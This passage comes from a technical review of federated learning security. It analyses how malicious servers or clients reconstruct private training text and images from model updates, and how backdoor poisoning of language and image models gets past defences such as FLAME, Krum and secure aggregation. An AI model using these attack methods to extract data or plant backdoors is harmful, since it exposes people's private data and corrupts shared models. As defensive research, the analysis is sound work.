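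Below that limit, DAGER can reconstruct whole batches of text exactly, according to *SOMP* (2026), which proposes a method for longer texts and larger batches. But the success of such attacks seems to vary with the model. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to averaged gradients from Pythia and GPT-J models and recovered no exact sentence with either, even below the limit.

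With LoRA, the server sees changes only to the added parameters. Guo and colleagues tested reconstruction under LoRA, though on image models. They recovered small images fairly well but failed on ImageNet photographs.

### A server that alters the model

A malicious server can do better by changing the model it sends out. In an attack called Robbing the Fed, it inserts a linear layer at the front of the network. Every neuron in this layer measures the same thing, such as the brightness of the image, but each has its own cutoff and responds only to images above it. Suppose one neuron has a cutoff of 0.4 and the next a cutoff of 0.5. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only the images with a brightness between 0.4 and 0.5. If there is just one, the division from the linear-layer example returns it exactly:

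$$x = \frac{\nabla_{W_i}L - \nabla_{W_{i+1}}L}{\nabla_{b_i}L - \nabla_{b_{i+1}}L}$$

With 1,000 such neurons and batches of 64, Guo and colleagues recovered 60 of 64 CIFAR-10 images and 61 of 64 ImageNet images. The larger size of the ImageNet images, which defeats most passive attacks, did not reduce recovery.

Other attacks change the network's parameters but not its structure. In one called Fishing, the server lowers the model's confidence in a chosen category, so that images from that category dominate the gradient. The server can then isolate one image from a large batch and search for it as if the client had trained only on that image. Some malicious servers can get around secure aggregation. In LOKI, which Guo and colleagues also describe, the server gives each client a differently altered model so that it can separate the clients' contributions after secure aggregation has summed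 them.

Guo and colleagues regard attacks in which the server alters the model as impractical because clients can easily detect them, and Du and colleagues call the assumption of a malicious server excessive. But a client can detect an altered model only if its software checks for one, and for a phone keyboard, the company that runs the server also writes that software.

The reassuring evidence on images therefore applies to an operator who follows the protocol, while Li and colleagues designed FLAIRS for one who may not. The premise that updates reveal private data is well supported when the operator is malicious. With a passive operator, it holds for small batches, few local steps and some language models, but looks weak for large photographs in modern networks. Even there, a failed reconstruction does not rule out membership or property inference, and Valadi and colleagues state that their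 results do not show gradients to be free of private information.

### What the released model gives away

The term "inference-resistant" in the full title of FLAIRS applies only to individual updates, not to the global model. Hiding the updates removes the direct link between a piece of data and the client who supplied it, but the data can still leak through the global model, which every client receives.

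Shrikanth and colleagues demonstrated this with an attacker who is just another client. It receives the global model before and after a round, $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$. If the server averages plain gradients from $c$ clients with learning rate $\eta$, the attacker can compute the average gradient and then remove its own, $G_{\text{own}}$:

$$G = \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}}{\eta} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

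The result, $R$, is the average gradient of all the other clients. With only two clients, it is exactly the other client's gradient. In a federation of two healthcare providers, like the Swedish pilot, an enclave that released a plain average would therefore let each provider work out the other's update.

With more clients, the attacker has to separate the mixed gradients. It first works out which tokens occur in the data, then assembles candidate sentences that fit both the gradient and ordinary language. For each candidate, it computes the gradient the sentence would have produced and checks whether that gradient is present in $R$ at a consistent strength. It then subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences, which makes the fainter gradients of other sentences easier to detect, and repeats the process.

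In a test with Pythia-160M, four clients each contributed 32 movie-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word, 51 of them in the first pass and the rest after subtraction. In another test, each of four clients contributed eight email passages of up to 48 tokens. The attack recovered all of them, even though their total length could reach twice the 768-token limit. Recovery fell to around 40% with 512 movie-review sentences and approached zero in much larger mixtures, so a round with thousands of phones would be far safer than one with a few hospitals. The attack works fully only on one family of architectures, which includes Pythia and GPT-J. With emails of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong, so the 100% precision claimed in the paper's abstract does not hold for longer texts.

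The attacker does not learn which client a sentence came from. That is little comfort if the sentence contains a name or a diagnosis.

Shrikanth and colleagues tried two simple defences in the four-client test. Clipping the gradients made no difference, because it rescales them without changing their content. Adding random noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level they tried, although partly correct sentences could still reveal some information.

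### What differential privacy adds

Noise that stops one attack may fail against the next. Differential privacy is a way to choose the noise so that a mathematical bound holds for any attack. Let $M$ be the training algorithm, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

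$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

With a small $\varepsilon$ and a tiny $\delta$, the released model would have been almost as likely without that person's data. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record was in the data. If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 1, seeing the model can raise the attacker's estimate to at most $e/(1+e)$, or 73%. If $\varepsilon$ is 8, the estimate can rise to 99.97%, so readers can tell little about how well a "differentially private" model protects people unless they know $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

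To get such a guarantee, the server typically clips every client's update to a maximum length and adds noise proportional to that length. Clipping limits how far one client can shift the total, and the noise hides a shift of that size. Each further round a client joins adds to what an attacker can learn, so the guarantee has to cover the whole training run.

The noise reduces accuracy less if the server adds it once to the total. When clients don't trust the server, each must add enough noise to hide its own update, so the total from $n$ clients contains about $\sqrt{n}$ times as much noise, or ten times as much for 100 clients. An enclave can add the noise once, inside protected hardware, so that the operator sees only the differentially private model and the accuracy is the same as with a trusted server. Kato and colleagues see this as an important use for an enclave.

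The privacy guarantee fails if the server leaves out the noise or cancels it. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) criticise many existing methods for relying on an honest server. Their method has randomly chosen clients audit the enclave to check for attempts by the operator to replay a round.

Differential privacy also works better in federations with many clients. When thousands of phones take part, each contributes a tiny part of the average, which a little noise will hide. If there are only ten hospitals, each contributes a tenth, and the noise needed to hide a whole hospital may ruin the model. The hospitals can protect individual patients instead, which takes less noise, but an attacker may then still learn what a hospital's patients have in common.

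## Why hiding updates makes poisoned ones harder to find

Secure aggregation hides individual updates without special hardware and reveals their sum, which is all that federated averaging needs. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) designed it for phones in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. *DisAgg* (2026) describes the resulting protocol, SecAgg, as the first practical secure aggregation protocol.

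### Masks that cancel in the sum

Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One of the two adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Write $x_u$ for the update of client $u$ and $p_{u,v}$ for the mask it shares with client $v$, with $p_{u,v} = -p_{v,u}$. The client sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_v p_{u,v} \pmod R$$

where "mod $R$" means that results wrap around at $R$, as hours do on a clock. When the server adds up everything it receives, each mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the sum of the updates remains.

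Suppose clients A, B and C each send a single parameter, which the rules limit to whole numbers from 0 to 33, and $R$ is 100. A's update is 5 and B's is 7. C is malicious, and its update is 60. A and B share the mask 38, A and C share 91, and B and C share 24.

$$\begin{aligned} \text{A sends}\quad & 5 + 38 + 91 = 134 \equiv 34\\ \text{B sends}\quad & 7 - 38 + 24 = -7 \equiv 93\\ \text{C sends}\quad & 60 - 91 - 24 = -55 \equiv 45 \end{aligned}$$

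The server adds 34, 93 and 45, gets 172, and wraps this around to 72, the correct sum of 5, 7 and 60. It can't trace the 60 to C, because it would have received the same three numbers if A had used 60, C had used 5, and their shared mask had been 36 instead of 91. It would also have received them if all three clients had used 24 and the masks had been 38, 72 and 7. All masks are equally likely, so the server can't even tell that anyone broke the limit of 33.

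Real updates need a mask for every parameter, so each pair of clients agrees on a short seed and expands it into the random numbers needed. Phones also drop out. If C loses its connection before sending, the server's sum still contains the masks that A and B share with C. The clients therefore split their secrets into shares and distribute them beforehand, so that a large enough group of survivors can help the server rebuild C's masks. If C was only slow, the server could then unmask C's late message and read the 60, so each client also adds a second, private mask. For any one client, the survivors give the server shares of the pairwise masks or of the private mask, but never both.

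All this adds little to what a phone has to send. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that each client would upload 1.73 times the normal amount with 1,024 clients and about a million parameters. The server's work is harder to scale, and *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding the masks as a major bottleneck. A later version, SecAgg+, pairs each client with only a few others. According to *DisAgg*, this reduces the server's work from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$ for $N$ clients.

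The protocol still requires some trust in the operator. The server passes on the phones' keys, and because phones can't verify each other's identity, it could impersonate them while doing so. One of the remedies Bonawitz and colleagues suggest is to run this step on hardware with remote attestation.

They also assume that every client follows the protocol. *Secure Aggregation Against Malicious Users* considers this assumption too strong because a client can inject a backdoor undetected. The attacker doesn't even have to make its update look ordinary because, as *SAFELearning* (2021) points out, it can submit any parameters.

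The third premise, that finding poisoned updates requires inspecting them individually, is correct for a server that has only the sum. But a client can prove properties of its update without revealing it, other clients can test the finished model, and noise can weaken a backdoor that nobody has found.

### Proving that an update is short

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter et al., 2021) uses such proofs to limit the length of a hidden update. The client sends a commitment to each parameter, which hides the value from the server and prevents the client from changing it later. The client then proves that the committed values lie within a permitted range. In the example above, C could not produce a valid proof for 60.

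The limit can apply to each parameter separately or to the length of the whole update, $\sqrt{\sum_j \Delta_j^2} \le B$. Honest clients know the bound $B$ and shrink their updates to fit. The proofs stay small because their size grows only with the logarithm of the number of range checks.

Lycklama and colleagues tested this kind of bound against attackers who know it and adapt to it. They trained models to recognise handwritten digits, with 30 of 3,383 clients taking part in each round, and on CIFAR-10, with 40 of 100. Model replacement in a single round worked on both tasks without a bound, but none of the three adaptive attacks worked in a single round with a bound of 4 on the digits or 5 on CIFAR-10. A client that took part in every round could normally keep the backdoor's success rate above 95% on the digits and 80% on CIFAR-10. A bound of 1 on the digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 prevented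 this with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy.

Those backdoors affected what the paper calls prototypical inputs, such as ordinary sevens that the model should read as ones. Green cars also count as prototypical in the paper, despite their rarity in CIFAR-10. Length bounds had limited effect on backdoors for rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style or planes of one particular airline. A model has to memorise unusual examples to do well on them, and few honest clients hold any that would correct a mislabelled one. A malicious client can therefore succeed with small updates. In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, a cap on length was similarly weak against unscaled updates sent over 300 rounds.

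A client can't as easily prove that its update passes a stricter filter. It can prove facts about its own update, but a rule such as FLAME compares each update with all the others, which the client doesn't know. Lycklama and colleagues consider such rules too resource-intensive to apply to hidden updates, because they would require general-purpose multi-party computation.

Other protocols make similar checks under different assumptions about who might cheat. In *ELSA*, Rathee, Shen and colleagues split the server's role between two servers and allow for malicious servers as well as malicious clients. *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning* uses a single aggregator to check that hidden values fall within a permitted range. Range checks still don't reveal whether an update of permitted size contains a backdoor.

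### Letting clients vote on the model

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) accept that a server cannot keep poisoned updates out without inspecting them. Their method, *BaFFLe*, instead looks for the damage in the aggregated model, which secure aggregation reveals anyway.

In each round, randomly chosen clients test the new global model on their own data. They compare its errors in each category with those of recent models and object if the change exceeds a threshold, which they derive from how much earlier models varied. If enough clients object, the server discards the new model and keeps the old one.

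On CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, Andreina and colleagues' method detected up to 100% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. Nguyen and colleagues object that honest clients may not have any data with the trigger. Andreina and colleagues had anticipated this and gave the testing clients no such data. Their method relies on the backdoor's side effects, because a model that has learned to classify green cars as birds will probably also make different mistakes on other cars or birds.

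Nguyen and colleagues' second objection is harder to answer. When there are only a few clients with uneven data, as in a federation of ten hospitals, a client can't tell whether the new model does badly because of a backdoor or because the client has too little data to judge it.

A backdoor without noticeable side effects would pass a comparison with recent models. Andreina and colleagues argue that an attacker can't tune a backdoor to data it has never seen, and they still detected most attackers who tuned backdoors on their own data. However, their benchmark attack was model replacement, which changes the model abruptly. Unscaled updates that build up a backdoor over hundreds of rounds change the model much less each time, and the comparison may miss this.

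Voting can reveal that a round was poisoned without anyone reading an update, but it doesn't identify who sent the poisoned update, so rejecting the round also discards the honest clients' work. If the same organisations take part in every round, one of them could stop the training altogether by sending an obvious backdoor each time. Malicious clients can also vote dishonestly, so the method needs an honest majority.

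### Adding noise without looking for the attacker

Differential privacy also limits malicious clients, but the limit weakens quickly when several of them cooperate. If the guarantee for one client is $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is zero, $k$ clients together can make any outcome up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$ times as likely. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the model would have a 0.1% chance of a certain flaw without an attack. One malicious client can raise this to at most 0.27%, but five can raise it to as much as 14.8%.

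Nguyen and colleagues measured how much noise it takes to remove a backdoor without any other defence. They used a model that detects attacks in the network traffic of household devices, and 40 of the 100 clients were malicious. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 left both the backdoor's success rate and ordinary accuracy at 100%. At 0.08, the backdoor's success rate fell to 3.5% and accuracy to 66.7%. At 0.10, the backdoor disappeared, but accuracy fell to 54.2%.

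A version that also clipped the updates did better, removing the backdoor on CIFAR-10 but lowering accuracy from 92.2% to 78.9%. On word prediction, 14% of the backdoor remained. Adding noise requires no assumption about what a poisoned update looks like. But it also weakens what the model has learned from honest clients, and an attacker can force the server to add more noise by controlling more clients.

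### Computing on updates that nobody can read

To filter updates without seeing them, a server must compute with hidden numbers. In multi-party computation, a client can split its update into two shares that add up to the real value. For the number 60, again modulo 100, the shares could be 83 and 77. One server gets 83 and the other gets 77, and each share looks random by itself. To add two clients' updates, each server adds the shares it holds.

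The servers have to communicate to multiply. They start with a prepared set of secret random numbers $a$, $b$ and $c = ab$, which they also hold only as shares. To multiply $x$ by $y$, they reveal the differences $E = x - a$ and $F = y - b$ and use

$$xy = EF + Fa + Eb + c$$

If $x$ is 3, $y$ is 4, $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 6, both differences are −2 and the result is 4 − 10 − 12 + 30 = 12. The servers see the differences, but these don't reveal $x$ or $y$ because $a$ and $b$ are random.

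Computing the cosine distance between two updates takes at least one multiplication per parameter. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs, so comparing all the pairs for a model with a million parameters takes almost five billion multiplications per round.

Comparing two hidden numbers takes more work than multiplying them. The shares 83 and 77 don't show whether the hidden number is large or small, so the servers typically break it into bits and compute on those, which requires more messages. A newer technique, function secret sharing, gives each server part of the comparison function instead of part of the data, which reduces the number of exchanges.

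Clustering consists largely of comparisons, and each result affects the next step. An ordinary program follows only the branch that the result selects, but a program on hidden data has to work through every branch because the choice would reveal something about the updates. The clustering method in FLAME, HDBSCAN, first builds a tree that links neighbouring updates, and Nguyen and colleagues found that this step required too much computation on hidden data. Their private version uses a simpler method, DBSCAN, which applies one distance threshold everywhere. The change barely affected accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 the private version removed all the poisoned models, whereas the original missed a few.

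Homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute on encrypted numbers without the key. Sums are fairly easy, but distances require multiplications and filters require comparisons, both of which take far more computation. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini (2025) note in *FuSeFL* that homomorphic encryption often slows training by several orders of magnitude. Someone must also hold the key, and they could read every update if they obtained the encrypted versions.

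### What non-collusion requires

With two servers, privacy depends on the servers never combining their shares. If they did, they could add 83 and 77 to recover the client's 60. The clients could not detect this, since the servers could do it privately and still return the correct result.

Two servers owned by the same company offer little protection, because one administrator may be able to access both. The servers should therefore belong to separate organisations that have legal or commercial reasons not to collude. Lycklama and colleagues think this is hard to achieve, and *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning* says it may be unrealistic for most uses. A group of hospitals may find it easier than a phone company, since two of the hospitals could run the servers. An enclave needs only one operator, but clients have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead.

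### Newer cryptographic systems

Some recent work makes multi-party computation faster without addressing backdoors. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini have pairs of clients train together on secret-shared data, so that neither the clients nor the servers see the whole model. In tests with handwritten digits on a single machine, their method was up to 13 times as fast as an earlier system, AriaNN-FL. They assume that all clients follow the protocol and that one of the two servers is fully trusted, and they explicitly exclude poisoning. The speed-up therefore does not count against the fourth premise, that cryptography is too slow for screening updates.

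*FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider, 2026) combines privacy with screening. It assumes that clients may lie about their updates but otherwise follow the protocol, and that both servers follow it too, though either may collude with clients. It therefore does not cover the malicious operator that FLAIRS is meant to withstand.

Each client sends a short random seed to one server and its update, masked with numbers generated from that seed, to the other. For a model with 100,000 parameters, the upload is 0.4 MB, about the same as without any protection, whereas ELSA's is 51.6 MB. The servers compute the Hamming distance (the number of differing bits) between each pair of updates and add up these distances for each client. They discard the update of any client whose total is more than two standard deviations from the mean, without learning which clients these are, and add noise to the sum of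 the remaining updates.

Bit differences take little work to compute on hidden data, but converting them into ordinary numbers takes much more. With 100 clients, the two servers exchange 7.00 GB per round, 6.80 GB of it for the filter. Chandran and colleagues state that the filter's traffic grows with the square of the number of clients, but the total they report only about doubles, from 3.46 GB for 50 clients to 7.00 GB for 100.

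They give no running times, but the amount of traffic sets a lower limit on them. Traffic grows in proportion to model size, so the 2.7-million-parameter network that Nguyen and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 would need about 93 GB for 50 clients. Sending that over a 10-gigabit connection takes 75 seconds, or about 27 if the servers do the preparation in advance. Even the shorter time is about 18 times what Li and colleagues report for their chip.

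The filter also seems unlikely to stop backdoors. Suppose eight honest clients each have a total distance of 100 and two malicious ones each have 200. The mean is 120 and the standard deviation is 40, so the cut-off is exactly 200 and both malicious clients stay in. If they each had 1,000 instead, the cut-off would rise to 1,000 and they would still stay in. A group of at least a fifth of the clients can never lie entirely above the cut-off, however extreme its updates are.

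The tests used the same share of malicious clients, 20%. When these clients trained on false labels, the digit-recognition model reached 68.8% accuracy with FLiPD, 77.2% with plain averaging and 83.6% with FLAME. The paper calls its tests backdoor attacks but reports only ordinary accuracy, not how often a trigger worked.

FLiPD therefore weakens the fourth premise only a little. It shows that clients can take part in hidden screening with almost no extra communication, but it doesn't show that a lightweight filter removes backdoors. The private version of FLAME has better evidence for backdoor removal, and Nguyen and colleagues consider even a round of several hours acceptable, since phones often report late anyway.

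Whether that is too slow depends on the number of rounds. Li and colleagues give a time of 766.1 seconds per round for FLAME under multi-party computation. At that rate, screening would take more than four days over 500 rounds and almost three months over 10,000. A few hospitals that train one round a night could easily wait 13 minutes.

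## Aggregation rules that filter, clip and add noise

Cryptography and enclaves can both hide the screening of updates from the operator, but neither improves the screening rule. FLAIRS runs FLAME on its chip, so it can stop only the backdoors that FLAME stops. The sixth premise in the case for trusted hardware is that such a rule removes backdoors. Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues strongly support this premise, but later tests by other groups mostly don't.

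### Krum picks a single update

Model replacement works because a plain average puts no limit on any client's influence. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no linear combination of the participants' updates can tolerate even one malicious participant. Their alternative, Krum, adopts the single update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients and $m$ is the maximum number assumed to be malicious.

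Suppose the global model is at the origin and four honest clients send (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (1, 0.2) and (1.1, −0.1), while a malicious fifth client sends (5, 0.5). With $n=5$ and $m=1$, each Krum score covers an update's two nearest neighbours. The attacker's score is 31.66, while (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) tie for the lowest at 0.04. Krum adopts one of these two and discards the other three honest updates.

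How far Krum's choice can stray depends on how much the honest updates differ. For a slightly adapted version, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a bound on the squared distance between the chosen update and the honest average. It is at most $\kappa$ times the honest updates' own mean squared distance from that average, where

$$\kappa = 6\left(1+\frac{m}{n-2m}\right)$$

With 4 malicious clients out of 20, $\kappa$ is 8, and with 9 it is 33. If hospitals with different patients send widely scattered updates, the bound is loose enough to allow a poisoned one. *Fall of Empires* (2019) also proves that Krum can move the model in the wrong direction when nearly half of the participants collude and know the honest gradients.

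### FLAME step by step

FLAME averages a majority of the updates instead of picking one. Once the clients have uploaded their work, the server computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_j\|}$$

The distance is 0 for two updates that point the same way, 1 for two at right angles and 2 for two that point in opposite directions. The four honest updates in the example are between 0.004 and 0.041 apart. If the attacker sends (0, 5) this time, that update is between 0.80 and 1.09 from the honest ones.

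HDBSCAN, FLAME's clustering method, then looks for a dense group. It links the closest updates first, merging small groups into larger ones. It considers only groups with at least $n/2 + 1$ members, which is three of the five clients here (rounding down). Links of at most 0.006 join the four honest updates, but adding the fifth update, (0, 5), requires a link of 0.80. The group of four is much denser, so HDBSCAN keeps it and labels the fifth update an outlier.

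The minimum cluster size lets FLAME handle several attacks at once. An older defence, Auror, splits the updates into two clusters and discards the smaller one. If some malicious clients send random models, these may fill the smaller cluster, leaving the backdoored models in the larger one with the honest models. FLAME treats every model outside the majority cluster as an outlier, however many groups those models form.

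The server next measures the length of every update and takes the median, $S$. It includes the rejected updates in this calculation, so that $S$ stays within the range of honest lengths as long as most clients are honest. In the example the lengths are 0.91, 1.00, 1.02, 1.10 and 5.00, and $S$ is 1.02. FLAME scales every accepted update longer than $S$ down to that length:

$$\bar\Delta_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right)$$

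This shortens (1.1, −0.1) to (1.016, −0.092) and leaves the other three honest updates unchanged. The server averages the $L$ accepted updates with equal weights and adds independent Gaussian noise to every parameter:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k\ \text{accepted}} \bar\Delta_k + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \lambda S$$

The average is (0.979, 0.052). Without any defence, the attacker would have moved it to (0.8, 1.04). Honest updates get shorter as training goes on, so the clipping bound and the noise, which are both tied to $S$, shrink too.

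The paper's text describes distances between updates, but its algorithm listing computes them between whole local models, so it is unclear which the server should compare. The two distances are the same only when the global model is at the origin. Around a global model at (10, 10), the clients that moved by (1, 0) and (0, 5) would hold the models (11, 10) and (10, 15), whose cosine distance is 0.03 instead of 1. Nguyen and colleagues argue that scaling up an update cannot change its angle, but this is true only if the server compares updates.

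### What clipping leaves for the noise

Now suppose the attacker sends (5, 0.5) again. Its direction is within one degree of the honest update (0.9, 0.1), so we assume the filter accepts all five updates. The median length is still 1.02, so clipping shortens the attacker's update to (1.015, 0.101). The average becomes (0.986, 0.062), compared with (1.8, 0.14) under plain averaging.

The attacker's update still shifts the average by 0.007 in the first parameter and 0.010 in the second, since the average without it would have been (0.979, 0.052). Adding noise is meant to mask this remaining shift. Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 for images and word prediction and to 0.01 for network traffic, which in the example gives noise with standard deviations of about 0.001 and 0.010. At the larger setting, the noise is roughly as large as the shift, but at the smaller setting, the shift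 is seven to ten times as large as the noise.

The gap widens with more malicious clients. If 20 out of 100 pass the filter with updates of length $S$ in a shared direction, they contribute $0.2S$ to the average in that direction. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of $0.001S$, which is 200 times smaller. Across the 2.7 million parameters of the CIFAR-10 network, however, the noise adds up to a vector about $1.6S$ long, longer than a typical client's update. This may be enough to disturb a fragile backdoor, but the cause would have to be the network's reaction to noise, since the noise in the attacker's direction is too small to obscure the attacker's contribution.

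### The original experiments

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on Reddit word prediction, CIFAR-10 images and network traffic from household devices. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 20 of 100 clients were malicious. The main attack, constrain-and-scale, trains the poisoned model to stay close to honest ones and scales its update. They also tested edge-case attacks, which use rare inputs, and projected gradient descent, which keeps the poisoned model within a set distance of the global one. The table gives percentages.

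| Attack | Data | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, FLAME | Ordinary accuracy, no defence | Ordinary accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit | 100 | 0 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 | 81.9 | 0 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| Constrain-and-scale | Device traffic | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Split trigger | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 3.2 | 57.4 | 76.2 |
| Edge-case | CIFAR-10 | 42.8 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
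| Projected gradient descent | CIFAR-10 | 56.1 | 0.5 | 68.8 | 65.1 |

The results cover five trigger phrases, 90 image backdoors and 13 kinds of attack by the Mirai malware. FLAME did much better than the alternatives. Against constrain-and-scale, Krum let the backdoor through every time on all three datasets and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 56.7%. Taking the median of each parameter removed the backdoor but left accuracy at 50.1%. The paper states that FLAME reduced accuracy by less than 0.4% in all experiments, but accuracy fell by 5.0 points in the edge-case test and 3.7 points in the test with projected gradient descent.

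FLAME's filter rejects many honest models. Nguyen and colleagues report a "true positive rate", which they define as the share of rejected models that were malicious. It was 22.2% on Reddit, 23.8% on CIFAR-10 and 59.5% on device traffic, so more than three quarters of the models rejected in the first two tests were honest. The accepted models were all honest on Reddit and device traffic, but nearly 14% of those accepted on CIFAR-10 were malicious, which left clipping and noise to limit their effect.

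Nguyen and colleagues also added FLAME's filter, and then its clipping, to their test of noise on device traffic. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 had no effect by itself. With the filter added, the backdoor success rate was zero, but accuracy was only 80.5%. Adding clipping brought accuracy back to 100%. The comparison included no noise level below 0.01, so it doesn't show whether the filter needed any noise.

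The adaptive settings seem to matter. On CIFAR-10, a simpler combination of two-way clustering, a fixed clipping bound of 1 and fixed noise of 0.01 let the backdoor work 51.9% of the time, compared with 0% for FLAME. On device traffic, a fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced accuracy to zero, while a bound of 10 let the backdoor succeed every time once clients poisoned at least 35% of their data.

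### The noise theorem

Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that the noise is sufficient. It starts from the two datasets in the definition of differential privacy, of which they take one to be clean and the other to be poisoned. If training on either gives almost the same distribution of models, they reason, the backdoor cannot have had much effect. Their theorem calls a model backdoor-free if the server adds noise with

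$$\sigma = \lambda S, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

The amount of noise required depends on the sensitivity, the most that a change in the data can move the model. Write $\Delta^{\text{s}}_i$ for the sensitivity of client $i$'s model. The server can't measure it, because it has no access to the data. The proof first shows that separate noise on each local model is equivalent to one dose of noise on the average, and then replaces the unknown sensitivities with the clipping bound:

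$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n (\Delta^{\text{s}}_i)^2 \approx S^2$$

The paper supports this step only with the hypothesis that sensitivity grows with a model's length. If every sensitivity equalled $S$, the left side would be $S^2/n$, which is a hundredth of the right side with 100 clients. The two sides match only if a typical sensitivity is $\sqrt n$ times $S$. This is impossible with more than four clients, because clipping limits each update to length $S$, so two updates are at most $2S$ apart. The approximation errs on the safe side, because it calls for more noise than the rest of the argument requires.

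Nguyen and colleagues use a second theorem to explain why filtering and clipping should reduce the noise needed. The theorem is that backdoored models with unusual angles or lengths are more sensitive, but they prove it only for a linear model, whose output is $\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta$. Here $\theta$ is the angle between the model's weights and an input, whereas FLAME's filter measures the angle between two clients' updates. They acknowledge that nobody has a proof for deep networks, even when all the data is in one place, and rely on experiments for those networks.

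The larger problem is the value of $\varepsilon$. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

With a common choice of $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the square root is 4.84, so $\varepsilon$ is about 4,840 when $\lambda$ is 0.001 and 484 when it is 0.01. The paper's appendix gives $\varepsilon$ as 3,705 for images, 4,191 for word prediction and 395 for device traffic, which correspond to values of $\delta$ between 0.0002 and 0.0013. Even when $\varepsilon$ is 395, an outcome can be $e^{395}$, or about $10^{171}$, times as likely with poisoned data as with clean data. A model that would almost never contain the backdoor after clean training could contain it with certainty after poisoning. The standard proof of the formula covers only values of $\varepsilon$ below 1.

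If we ignore a client's effect on the filter and the median, one clipped client out of 100 can move the average by at most $2S/100$. This would divide each $\varepsilon$ by 50 and lower the value for images to 74. But $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of malicious clients who cooperate, so with 20 of them it would be about 1,480. The theorem gives no useful guarantee at the noise levels that Nguyen and colleagues used, so the evidence for FLAME has to come from the experiments.

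A small $\varepsilon$ might not help either. *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) tested differentially private training on network-intrusion data with $\varepsilon$ between 0.3 and 16. The training reduced accuracy only slightly but did not mitigate the backdoor. A likely reason is that such training usually limits the effect of one record, while a malicious client can poison any number of records.

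### Attackers who know the rule

FLAME is meant to withstand attackers who know how it works, and Nguyen and colleagues tested it against several such attacks using device traffic data. Splitting 40 malicious clients among up to eight backdoors didn't help the attacker, and neither did adding noise to the poisoned models. In a harder test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and poisoned varying shares of their data, from 5% to 20%, so that no clear gap separated them from the honest clients.

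In that test, the filter rejected no malicious models, and only 33% of the models it accepted were honest. It must have accepted all 80 malicious models and only about 40 of the 120 honest ones, which raised the malicious share from 40% to 67%. The backdoor worked every time when the filter was used alone, but never when clipping and noise were added, and ordinary accuracy was then 100%. Nguyen and colleagues explain that poisoned updates this close to honest ones have too little effect to survive the noise. This is their best evidence for clipping and noise, but on this dataset they used ten times as much noise, relative to $S$, as on images.

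*Hammer and Anvil* reports much worse results on CIFAR-10 with a stronger attacker that knows the aggregation rule and its settings and sees all the honest updates before sending its own. With 2 malicious clients out of 20, the backdoor worked 55.6% of the time against FLAME, and with 8 it worked 98.3% of the time. Ordinary accuracy stayed at 80% or more. With a single malicious client, the backdoor worked 97.3% of the time against Krum and 90.5% of the time against a cap on update length.

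The paper attributes these failures to the distance between poisoned and honest updates. Filters and caps work against large deviations but must accept small ones for the model to learn. FLAME filters updates with unusual angles, clips those with unusual lengths, and adds noise to counter small numbers of attackers. Many clients that each deviate a little can get past all three defenses. An enclave would make such an attack harder because outsiders cannot read the honest updates inside it. But malicious clients can still estimate those updates from their own clean data, so the risk probably lies between the two papers' results.

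Attackers can also learn from the rule's decisions. *3DFed* (Li, Ye and colleagues) presents an attack that checks whether the server has accepted its poisoned updates and adjusts later ones accordingly. The attacker gets this feedback from the global model, which every client receives, so encrypting the updates doesn't prevent it. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examines a round in which 4 of 20 clients used 3DFed. Some of the poisoned updates were shorter than the honest ones. Their cosine distance from honest updates was around 1.08, which is within the range between honest updates themselves (one pair was 0.23 apart and another 1.54), so a filter based on direction couldn't separate them.

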